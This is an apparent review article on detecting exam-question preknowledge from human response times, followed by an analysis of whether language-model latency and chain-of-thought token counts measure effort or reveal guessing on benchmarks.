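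The natural baseline for a candidate's speed on leaked items is their speed on the other items. Sinharay (2020), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Response Times*, built a statistic from the difference between these two speeds and proved that it follows the standard normal distribution when there is no advance knowledge. With 64 leaked items and 106 others, the statistic for the average cheater in the example would still be about 4.4 standard deviations from zero after allowing for the uncertainty in both speeds.

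These figures are sensitive to small correlations among the residuals. If each pair of residuals on the 64 items had a correlation of 0.1, the cheat's average result would fall from 5.5 standard deviations to about 2. Such correlations arise when people tire, warm up or know one topic particularly well. Verbić's pupils were slower than usual on the first seven items of the test. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes software that can model changes in a person's speed during a test, which removes some of this dependence. It cannot show whether someone was fast on one topic because they had been taught it well or because they had seen a leaked paper.

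### Results from licensing examinations

To test such methods on real candidates, researchers need an exam whose cheats were identified by other means. The exam that Chen and colleagues analysed comes close. Its operators combined data analysis with an investigation that drew on other information, and labelled 41 of the 1,624 candidates as likely cheats and 64 of the 170 items as leaked.

Chen and colleagues' model assigns each candidate a probability of having advance knowledge and each item a probability of having leaked, without being given these labels. When a candidate with advance knowledge answers a leaked item, the model raises the odds of a correct answer and lowers the expected response time. The fitted model multiplied the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 69%.

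The researchers then used the labels to check the rankings:

| Basis for the ranking | AUC for candidates | AUC for items |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, or share of right answers on the item | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average log time | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Model using answers only | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Model using answers and times | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Total scores were almost useless for detecting cheats, since a high score usually means that the candidate knows the subject. A simple average of response times worked much better, but times added little once the model could compare each candidate's answers on leaked items with those on other items. In simulated data that followed the model's assumptions, the version with times typically reached an AUC of about 0.98. The simulated cheats gained more from the leak than the real ones apparently did, so real candidates breaking the assumptions doesn't fully explain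 the gap between the simulated and real results.

An exam board also needs a cutoff for deciding whom to accuse, which an AUC does not provide. Chen and colleagues start with the most suspicious candidate and keep adding people while the average probability of innocence among those flagged stays below a chosen limit. A limit of 1% produced 26 flags, 5% produced 47, and 10% produced 65. If the model is right, we would expect at most two or three of the 47 to be innocent. That error rate comes from the model, and the researchers do not report how many of the 41 labelled candidates were flagged, so the study does not measure what share of cheats were caught or what share of innocent people were flagged.

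The labels have weaknesses too. They rest partly on data analysis, so a statistical method may agree with them for the wrong reason. When the method flags a cheat whom the operators missed, that counts as a false alarm, which makes the method look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues regard the flags as an initial screening that needs confirmation from other evidence.

Qian and colleagues studied two other large licensing exams. They estimated what was normal for each item from candidates who sat the exam early, before leaks were likely to have spread, and then looked for unexpectedly quick correct answers among later candidates. In one exam they flagged 2 of 1,172 candidates and 2 of 111 items. In the other, which was adaptive, they flagged no candidates or items. Without independently identified cheats, it is unclear whether the exams were clean or the method missed people.

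### Whether seeing an item shortens the response time

Zopluoglu, Kasli and Toton (2020) point out in *The Effect of Item Preknowledge on Response Time* that all these methods assume people with advance knowledge respond at a different pace from others. An experiment can test this directly because the researchers control who sees the items in advance. In *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data Using Conditional Scaling*, Toton and Maynes (2019) gave 93 undergraduates a 25-item mathematics test from the GRE, the American graduate admission exam. One group started immediately. The others first spent up to 20 minutes studying 12 of the items, some with the correct answers and some without.

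| | No items seen | Items seen | Items and answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Average score on the 12 shared items | 7.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Average time on a shared item | 77 s | 33 s | 20 s |
| Average time on one of the other 13 items | 98 s | 104 s | 124 s |

Students who had seen the items without the answers scored only about one point higher than those who had seen nothing, but they took less than half as long. A short response time may show that a person has seen the question before, with or without its answer. The exposed students were no faster than the others on the unseen items, so general speed does not explain the difference.

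Toton and Maynes compared each log response time with those of unexposed students who had also got the item right, or also got it wrong. They then used a clustering program to divide the students into two groups by the similarity of their residuals, without using any information about who had seen which items. Among the 70 students with complete data, 44 of the 46 exposed students fell in one group and all 24 unexposed students in the other. Detecting 96% of the exposed students with no false positives is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The exposed students had studied accurate copies of nearly half the items minutes before the test, and the unexposed group supplied the standard for normal times. Both researchers worked for a test-security company.

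Real leaks can be much less informative. Toton and Maynes describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote down what they remembered of a test and others studied those notes. The notes were mostly vague, and the people who studied them scored no better than those who had none. Someone who cheats using a bad source may answer no faster and score no higher, in which case detectors based on these effects will miss them.

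Candidates can also be fast for many innocent reasons. An expert who is fast throughout the exam isn't a problem, because the model estimates a high speed for her and predicts short times. A specialist is harder to clear. If most of the leaked items concern kidney disease, a kidney nurse may be fast and correct on exactly those items. It would be fairer to compare her with other kidney nurses, or to check her times on kidney questions that did not leak, than to compare her with all candidates.

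Someone who retakes an exam and sees the same item again has advance knowledge without having cheated. The nearest parallel in the experiment is the students who saw only the questions, and their times fell sharply. Exam boards can check for retakes in their own records of who received which item. They have no such records for practice courses, and Toton and Maynes note that some disreputable courses build practice tests from live exam questions. A customer may believe she is doing ordinary revision, but her residuals would resemble those of someone who knowingly bought the same questions.

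People who remember a question may still get it wrong. *Upon Repeated Reflection* studied online survey-takers, many of whom had often seen the well-known puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball. Right answers to the original puzzle were only slightly slower than the tempting wrong one, which fits the idea that some people were recalling the right answer and others the wrong one. In a variant, the right answer was the price of the bat instead of the ball, and people who gave the ball's price answered much faster than those who gave the bat's. Altering an item this way can separate memory from skill, because someone reciting an old answer should get the new version wrong, while an expert should still solve it.

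Cheaters can also slow down on purpose. Toton and Maynes argue that a cheater who rushes through the leaked items and then idles on one question to lengthen her total time would still stand out, because she would have many fast residuals and one very slow one. They did not test this, and a more careful cheater could wait a plausible time on every item. Her answers might still reveal the cheating, since Chen and colleagues' model reached an AUC of 0.87 without using response times.

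### When the leaked items are unknown

If investigators find a copy of the leaked questions, they can compare each candidate's performance on those questions and on the rest of the exam, but the comparison is weaker if questions are put in the wrong group. Kasli, Zopluoglu and Toton (2023), in *A Deterministic Gated Lognormal Response Time Model to Identify Examinees*, found that their method, which gives each person one speed with advance knowledge and another without it, depends heavily on a correct list of leaked questions. Toton and Maynes describe a related method, by Belov, that needs a set of questions believed to be secure. It worked when up to 15% of that set had leaked, but not at 30%.

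If the comparison group includes many people who have already seen an item, the item's average time falls and their quick answers can look ordinary. Toton and Maynes showed this with data from 93 students, 60 of whom had given about 720 answers to items they had seen in advance. They found 521 unusually fast answers in the data when they used only the unexposed students as the comparison group, but only 57 when they used all 93. Early candidates or pilot tests can supply a cleaner standard if nobody leaked the exam before its first day.

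Some signs of a leak can be detected without response times. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, simulated leaks and found two such signs particularly sensitive. A leaked item discriminates less well between strong and weak candidates than it did in earlier versions of the test, because some weak candidates now get it right. The same people also tend to answer the leaked items correctly, more often than their ability would predict. When 10% of candidates knew 11 of 80 items, an index that combined these signs with changes in difficulty identified all 11 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, or three to four items.

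Chen and colleagues' model looks for cheats and leaked items together, which requires further assumptions. Its basic form assumes that every cheat knows all the leaked items, but real candidates may have bought different parts of the exam from different sellers. The model also treats any departure from normal behaviour as advance knowledge, so a second skill that only some items require could look like a leak. Exam boards may tolerate more false alarms for items than for people, since dropping a sound question costs money but accuses nobody. When the researchers limited leaked items to 1% of those left unflagged, the model flagged 101 of the 170 items. At least 37 of these were not on the operators' list of 64.

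A leaked answer key that contains mistakes can provide better evidence of advance knowledge than response times. Investigators score each candidate's answers against both the official key and the leaked one, and look for people who do significantly better on the leaked key. This evidence can be stronger because expertise, practice or a naturally quick pace can explain fast correct answers, but not why a candidate repeats the leaked key's errors.

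## What response time means for a language model

A person's response time includes reading the question and pressing a key, and testers know roughly how long these take. A language model's response time depends largely on the computer it runs on, how many other people are using that computer, and how much text the model writes. Some exam studies still treat it as a trait of the model. *From algorithms to operating room*, which tested four models on China's exam for attending anaesthesiologists, gave each model a mark for "thinking speed". GPT-3.5 got the highest mark for answering in 1.2 seconds, and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest for taking 42.9 seconds. But DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for GPT-3.5.

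### What makes up the elapsed time

When a model runs on a provider's servers, the time between sending a question and receiving the complete answer has five parts:

$$T = T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{read}} + \frac{N}{v} + T_{\text{tools}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes and $v$ is its writing speed in tokens per second.

Network time is how long the question takes to reach the data centre and the answer takes to come back. It is usually a fraction of a second, but can be more on a poor connection. At the data centre, the request may wait in a queue until a machine has room for it. An evaluator who sends hundreds of benchmark questions at once can create this queue, and the last questions will then take longest only because they waited longest.

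Next, the model reads the prompt, which is the question plus any instructions and documents that come with it. It processes the prompt's tokens mostly in parallel, so a service that writes 50 tokens a second may read several thousand a second. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it and requires another pass through the model. For a reasoning model, writing usually takes most of the time. An answer of 2,000 tokens, including the chain of thought, takes 40 seconds at 50 tokens a second and 10 seconds at 200.

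Tool calls add the time that searches, calculations or programs take to run. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* compared models that answered directly with the same models in a system that looked up information in several steps. The lookup system raised the average response time from 54 to 324 seconds. The small model Llama3-Med42-8B went from 1.4 to 108 seconds, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 151 to 283. The small model's speed advantage over the larger one therefore fell from about 100 times to less than three times. The models presumably spent some of the added time writing about the search results, so total response time alone does not show how long the searches took.

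Studies also differ in whether they stop timing at the first token of the answer or at the last. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* reports an average latency of 34.7 milliseconds for answers of about 72 tokens. Producing the whole answer in that time would require more than 2,000 tokens a second, even with no network delay, so the reported latency probably doesn't cover the complete answer. In that study, neither latency nor token count significantly predicted whether the model's first diagnosis was right.

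### How the same answer can take different amounts of time

The 40-second and 10-second answers in the example can be identical word for word. In van der Linden's lognormal model, this fourfold difference in speed is as suspicious as a candidate answering a 60-second item in 15 seconds. If the service is four times faster throughout the test, the language model's estimated speed will account for the difference. But if the service speeds up halfway through, the later answers may look as if the language model had seen the items in advance.

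A language model's writing speed depends on the hardware and the model's design. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) measured several models on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors. Gemma 4 26B-A4B produced 94,000 tokens a second and Gemma 4 31B produced 33,000, although the two models are similar in total size. The first uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, while the second uses all of its parameters.

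These totals are for the whole machine, which works on many requests at once. Providers group requests into batches because a processor can generate the next token of many answers in a single pass. If 1,000 users shared the 33,000 tokens a second equally, each would get 33, and a 2,000-token answer would take about a minute. With fewer users, each would probably get a faster answer. Batch size can cause tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a token, but it doesn't otherwise affect what the model writes.

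Caching saves work by storing earlier results. If 500 benchmark questions begin with the same long instructions, the server can process those instructions once and reuse the result, so the first question takes longer than the rest. Some services also store complete answers and, when someone repeats a question, return the stored answer almost immediately without running the model. An evaluator who looked only at the response time might mistake this for memorisation.

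In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and continues from there. The standard rule for accepting tokens gives the final text the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. Predictable text comes out faster because the large model accepts more of the draft. A recalled answer might therefore appear quickly, but so would stock phrases and routine code.

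Routing is a special case because it can change the answer as well as the response time. Sending a request to another copy of the same model affects only the time. But according to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. A quick answer may therefore mean that the router classified the question as easy.

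Response time also doesn't track total effort when a model makes several attempts in parallel. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one long attempt at proving a theorem with several short attempts that skipped the chain of thought, using an automatic checker to recognise a valid proof. On one set of theorems, the short attempts together used 3.9 times fewer tokens than the long one, but the time fell further, by a factor of 6.5. The short attempts solved about as many problems (36.4%, compared with 34.8% for the long one).

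### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Response time depends on many things besides the question, so researchers who want to measure a model's effort usually count the tokens in its chain of thought. De Varda and colleagues did this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they decided against processing time because it depends more on hardware than on the effort a model puts into a problem. A given answer has the same token count on a fast server and a slow one, but token counts are an imperfect measure of effort for other reasons.

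The most obvious influence on response length is the effort setting, which lets users choose how much a model should reason. *Exstill* reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lengthens its typical answer on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. A cut-off of 5,000 tokens would therefore be longer than the typical answer at the lower setting but less than half as long as the typical answer at the higher one. Settings with the same name may also differ between companies, so "low" at one may not mean the same budget as "low" at another.

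Much of the extra text that models produce at high effort settings makes little difference to accuracy. Wani and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2 imply that going from medium to the highest effort multiplied the tokens by about 5.9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model used about 3.3 times as many tokens and scored half a point lower. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the much shorter answers at medium effort as guesses.

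With other models, the effort setting may barely affect the length. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort levels. On arithmetic, the average token count was practically the same at low and high effort. They suggest that the setting limits how much these models can write, while training determines how much they do write on each item.

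A token cap is a stricter limit. If the evaluator allows 8,000 tokens, any response that would have run longer is recorded as 8,000, however hard the problem is. Without a cap, a model that gets stuck can produce a very high count. Wani and colleagues excluded one comparison in which Grok 4.20 wrote 48,000 tokens with reasoning switched on and 870,000 with it off. They suspect the version without reasoning got into a loop or failed to stop.

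Features of a question that have little to do with its difficulty can also change the count. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when a decision task had a preselected default. The researchers suggest that the model may have done extra reasoning about the default.

Training also gives models different writing habits. *Muted Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of training a small model to imitate a larger one. At the sixth step of an example task, the model trained in the standard way wrote 776 tokens, 723 of them rereading the question in its chain of thought. The model trained in the new way wrote 119 tokens and issued a more precise command. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers made a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Its answers to mathematics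 problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. Someone comparing the two versions by token count might conclude that the modified one was trying less hard.

Many companies hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, whose length is a poor guide to the length of the original. Some providers report the number of hidden tokens, often because they charge for them, but an outsider cannot check that number against the text. When a model does not show its reasoning tokens separately, *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) uses the length of the whole output instead. This works only if the output count includes the hidden tokens. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running a reasoning model, so counting only the visible answer would usually miss nearly all of the output.

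Even when the full text is available, different models divide it into tokens differently. One tokeniser may treat a six-digit number as two tokens and another as six. The same 1,500-word solution might come to 2,000 tokens for one model and 2,400 for another. This matters less when researchers compare items within one model, but token counts can still exaggerate the effort on items with many numbers or unusual symbols.

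Some computation leaves no readable trace. A model does many calculations for every token, including the first token of the answer, and a large model does more per token than a small one. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens could replace a chain of thought on some tasks, and other work in which models reasoned through internal numerical states without writing intermediate text. A count of zero reasoning tokens therefore shows only that the model wrote no reasoning.

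### Whether people and models spend more effort on the same items

De Varda and colleagues tested whether token counts track how difficult people find a problem. They gave human volunteers and reasoning models the same problems from seven types of task, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles with coloured grids. For each problem, they compared people's average response time with the number of tokens in the model's chain of thought. Hu and Wang report that, for DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation within a task was 0.57 and the correlation between task averages was 0.97. The second figure rests on only seven points and largely reflects the fact that arithmetic was quick and the grid puzzles were slow for both people and models. Arthur reports that de Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five other open-weight models.

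Item length alone could produce such a correlation, since people need more time to read longer items and a model may write more about them. Arthur therefore controlled for length in a study of abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation for a set of observations). Each item gave two observations, from the beginning and end of a short story, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. The items averaged 33.5 words. Arthur compared 120 people, who each answered 40 of the 160 items, with seven reasoning models and one ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3.

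The correlation between item length and human response time was 0.67. If token counts had a correlation of 0.5 with item length, length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between token counts and human times. Arthur reports correlations only after removing this effect. He predicted the logarithms of token count and human time from prompt length, then correlated the residuals. A positive partial correlation means that the model tends to write more than expected for an item's length when people take longer than expected for its length.

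| Model | Partial correlation with human times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 89.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | 0.20 | 83.8% |

All eight correlations were statistically significant, so length does not explain the whole match. But even for GPT-OSS-120B, token counts accounted for only about 30% of the remaining variation in human times between items. That model also had the lowest accuracy, although the differences in accuracy were small. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly higher than for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, so the match may not come from training a model to reason.

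Some of the mismatch comes from chance variation in how much a model writes. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each item and averaged the token counts, which raised its partial correlation from 0.41 to about 0.55. The human times were also averages, over roughly 30 people per item. These correlations therefore describe item averages, and the time a person takes or the number of tokens a model writes for a single answer is much less predictable.

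*AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation* (Davidson, 2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of task. The length of three frontier models' chains of thought predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports a weaker match in models that learned to reason by imitation. The average correlation with human times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for models that learned from its output.

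Researchers disagree about what the match means. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argue that if the tokens reflected necessary work, removing them should make the model worse. They changed the length of GPT-OSS-120B's chain of thought or removed it on six of de Varda's tasks, with little effect on accuracy in five. On a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for one-digit as for two-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit ones. They suggest that the models may have seen longer worked solutions for harder problems in training, and now reproduce that pattern whether or not the text helps.

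Hu and Wang defend the match with a larger set of 168 arithmetic items. They made sums harder in four ways, for example by adding a third number or requiring a carry. The harder version led to more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons across two models, two formats and three effort levels. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the models showed some signs of the same pattern. This is hard to explain if the models write a standard amount for every sum, but it is compatible with their having learned in training how much to write for each kind of sum.

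Hu and Wang also found that the correlations with human times were nearly the same at low, medium and high effort. They take this as a sign that the match is robust. But by their own standard, an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the effort setting doesn't change the length of the text, and on most tasks the length hardly changed. Their statistical tests of the difference between settings were also inconclusive.

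According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied to their critics that they were claiming that people and models both do more work on more demanding problems, not that both go through the same steps. The result from Vankov and colleagues matters most for detecting guesses, because a short chain of thought is evidence of a guess only if the missing text was needed to find the answer.

### Why the match does not supply a cut-off for guessing

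A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, but not how large they are. If a model wrote ten times as many tokens on every item, its correlation with human times would be the same. Two models could therefore correlate equally well with human times even if one used 200 tokens on a typical item and the other used 2,000. This means the correlation can't be used to set a token count below which a model must be guessing.

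People can't answer a question faster than they can read it unless they skip some of it. At four words a second, one of Arthur's items takes about eight seconds to read, so a person who answers in one second cannot have read it all. Arthur removed participants with implausibly fast responses for this reason. A model, however, processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token, and it doesn't need time to find and press a key. If it answers "B" straight away, it has processed as much of the question as if it had written 5,000 tokens first. Its answer may still not depend on the question, since a model can choose an option from the option's wording alone, but the token count doesn't show whether this happened.

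One could instead set the cut-off at a fixed share of the typical token count for each model and item, as is done with response times for humans, and flag answers that fall below it. The rate of false alarms would depend on how much the model's token count varies between runs. Arthur measured this variation at different temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model choose less likely tokens more often). The table applies his figures to a cut-off at half the typical token count, assuming that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve.

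| Model | Temperature | Standard deviation of log token count | Ordinary runs below half the typical count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 0.42 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 0.76 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 1.63 | 34% |

The same rule would flag almost none of DeepSeek-R1's ordinary answers but a third of GPT-OSS-20B's at a temperature of 2, which is higher than its developer recommends. A cut-off at a tenth of the typical count would cause very few false alarms at normal temperatures. But an answer that short could have many causes, such as a lower effort setting, a router that chose a different model, or a problem the model can solve without writing out the steps.

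Testers justified the cut-offs for humans by showing that rapid answers were right about as often as blind guesses. A cut-off for models would need the same support, but the available evidence suggests that models' faster answers are more often right. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, four of six models were significantly faster on surgery questions they got right. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 seconds for wrong ones. The reason could simply be that models answer easy questions both faster and more accurately.

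*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) removed this ambiguity by comparing right and wrong answers to the same item. The reasoning models spent more tokens on an item when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time. The human pattern isn't universal, since Verbić's pupils were slower on many easy questions when they answered wrongly. For the models in Wang's study, a cut-off that treated the shortest answers to an item as guesses would tend to discard right answers and keep wrong ones.

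## Whether a short chain of thought indicates a guess

Wang compared repeated answers by the same language model. Comparing different models gives the opposite result, since those that write longer chains of thought tend to be better at mathematics. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this link to estimate a model's ability from both its answers and the length of its chains of thought.

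### Chain length as evidence of ability

Their statistical model, LaRT for short, adapts van der Linden's hierarchical model, with token counts in place of response times. One part is an item response curve. The chance that language model $i$ gets item $j$ right is

$$P(R_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_j\theta_i + b_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is ability, $a_j$ is the item's discrimination, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped and closely resembles the Rasch model's logistic curve. A higher $b_j$ means an easier item, so the item's difficulty on the ability scale is $-b_j/a_j$.

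Another part describes $T_{ij}$, the number of tokens that the language model writes before its final answer:

$$\log T_{ij} \sim N(\omega_j - \varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_j)$$

The parameter $\omega_j$ is the item's typical length on the log scale, and $\tau_i$ is the language model's speed, which is high if it writes little. The coefficient $\varphi_j$ is the effect of speed on length for that item, and $\lambda_j$ is the remaining variance. If $\omega_j$ is 8 and $\varphi_j$ is 0.5, a language model of average speed typically writes about 3,000 tokens, one a standard deviation faster writes about 1,800, and one a standard deviation slower writes about 4,900.

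The last part links the two traits:

$$(\theta_i, \tau_i) \sim N\left(0, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ determines how much the token counts contribute to the ability estimate. Xu and colleagues set it to −0.8 in their simulations. At that value, a language model one standard deviation slower than average has an expected ability 0.8 standard deviations above average before any answers are scored.

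With many items, the precision of the ability estimate (one divided by its variance) is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} + I$$

where $I$ is the information from the right and wrong answers. Without the token counts, $\rho$ is effectively zero and the first term is 1. With a correlation of −0.8, it rises to 2.8. Suppose a test has 30 items that match the language model's ability and have a discrimination of 0.75. The answers then contribute about 10.7, and adding the token counts reduces the standard error from 0.29 to 0.27. With 500 such items, the standard error falls by only about half a percent.

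Xu and colleagues applied LaRT to more than 80 open models, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to recent reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. They ran many of the models with two prompts, one with a worked example and one without, which gave 138 combinations of model and prompt. The questions came from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and three smaller sets of competition problems, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. The researchers capped each response at 10,240 tokens.

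The estimated correlation between ability and speed was strongly negative on all four benchmarks, but it was weakest on MATH500 and became stronger as the benchmarks became harder. Language models with higher estimated ability therefore wrote longer chains, especially on hard problems. However, the sample mixes ordinary language models with reasoning models. Training a model to reason at length usually also improves its mathematics, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between the two types. It doesn't show that a given model does better when it writes more.

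To test LaRT's practical benefit, Xu and colleagues combined the three smaller benchmarks into a set of 100 questions. They estimated the item parameters from 100 of the model and prompt combinations. For each of the other 28, they estimated ability from 80 questions and predicted how likely each of the remaining 20 answers was to be right, repeating this over five rounds to cover all 100 questions. The average gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.183 with LaRT and 0.269 with ordinary item response theory. LaRT's average gap was smaller in every round, by 0.013 to 0.156.

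The two methods also rank some language models differently. On AIME25, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 got 15 questions right with an average of 5,168 tokens, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 got 14 right with 5,922. Ordinary item response theory ranked the Thinking version higher, but LaRT ranked the Instruct version higher. Writing more did not always lead to a higher rank, since Qwen3-32B also got 14 right and averaged 8,333 tokens but stayed below both. Still, a method that rewards length can be gamed. If the item parameters are already fixed, a developer could raise a model's estimated ability by making it write more, even if its answers stayed the same.

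LaRT has no category for guessed answers. For a language model with a given estimated ability and speed, it treats the length of a chain of thought as unrelated to whether the answer is right. One very short chain slightly raises the estimated speed, and so slightly lowers the estimated ability, but the answer still counts fully toward the ability estimate, whereas the effort-moderated model for human tests gives a rapid answer no weight in that estimate.

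The AIME25 data may nevertheless include something like guessing. Typical chain length rose with benchmark difficulty, except on AIME25, the hardest. Xu and colleagues suggest that some weak language models failed to produce a valid chain and gave a wrong answer early. This resembles a student skipping the hardest questions, but a model may also stop early because it cannot follow the required format.

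### Shorter chains on the same question

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) found that the answer a language model reached with its shortest chain of thought tended to be among its best, whereas it would tend to be among the worst if short chains usually came from guesses. The researchers had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the answer with the shortest chain, the one with the longest chain and a random one. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 questions each.

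| Language model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

For LN-Super-49B, answers with the shortest chains of thought were correct 34.5 percentage points more often than those with the longest. The researchers excluded responses that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, many of which were stuck in a loop, so such responses do not explain the low accuracy of the longest chains.

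The shortest chain's advantage over a random chain was less consistent. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B was right 66.7% of the time with its shortest chain and 72.3% with a random one. The results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting unusually long chains than for choosing the shortest.

Hassid and colleagues also tested the four models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The shortest chains were right between 64.7% and 75.8% of the time, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. But these chains were short only by comparison, averaging between 2,790 and 8,116 tokens on GPQA-Diamond and between 5,791 and 12,750 on the mathematics questions. These figures do not cover answers given after only a few dozen tokens.

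One explanation for the pattern is that pursuing a wrong approach makes a chain longer. The researchers found that shorter chains contained fewer backtracks, where the language model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. A run that finds a workable method early can stop, while one that doesn't may keep trying and still fail. Length would then be a result of the model's difficulty rather than its cause. Training may also matter, since models they fine-tuned on short chains improved, while fine-tuning on long chains brought no significant gain.

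This result conflicts with LaRT's assumption that length and correctness are unrelated once ability, speed and the item are known. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some language models write long, mistaken chains on hard items, and that a single correlation for all models may describe this poorly.

### Why one cut-off fails for two models

Both findings can be true, because a better language model can write more on average than a worse one while each writes less when it is right. In an invented example, language model A is right 80% of the time and writes 6,000 tokens on average (5,500 when right and 8,000 when wrong). Language model B is right 50% of the time and writes 2,500 tokens on average (2,000 when right and 3,000 when wrong).

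Suppose each gives 100 answers, all exactly the average length for their kind, and an evaluator flags every answer below a fixed length as a guess.

| Cut-off | Flagged answers | Right among the flagged | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 tokens | B's 50 right answers | 100% | 53% |
| 4,000 tokens | All 100 of B's answers | 50% | 80% |
| 7,000 tokens | All except A's 20 wrong answers | 72% | 0% |

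With a cut-off of 4,000 tokens, the rule only separates the two language models. The answers it flags are less accurate than the rest, which makes the rule seem to work, but half of them are right. With a cut-off of 2,500, it flags only right answers. Averaging over all 200 answers would hide the problem, since right answers average about 4,150 tokens and wrong ones about 4,430.

Hassid and colleagues found that hard questions still need longer chains of thought than easy ones. A fair comparison therefore uses chains that the same language model produced for the same question with the same settings.

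### Answering without a written chain

Some short responses have no chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* produced such responses with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that normally writes a private chain and then a worked solution. The researchers replaced the chain with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and the model continued from there. It still wrote out the steps of its solution, so the experiment removed the search for a method but not all the visible reasoning.

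On two sets of formal theorems, the model proved about as many theorems in one attempt without a chain of thought as it did with a full chain, while writing 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. An automatic checker verifies each proof, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. On the other mathematics and programming benchmarks, skipping the chain reduced accuracy on a single attempt when the researchers set no token limit, but the answers without it were still not just guesses.

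The researchers also compared the two formats under the same token limit, making the model give its final answer when it reached the limit. With a limit of 700 tokens on AMC23, the model scored 51.3% without the chain and 28.9% with it, probably because 700 tokens were often enough for a direct solution, while a model using the normal chain was still exploring when it was cut off. At around 3,500 tokens, the normal format scored higher on a single attempt. Responses of the same length can therefore differ greatly in accuracy, depending on what the model was doing when it stopped.

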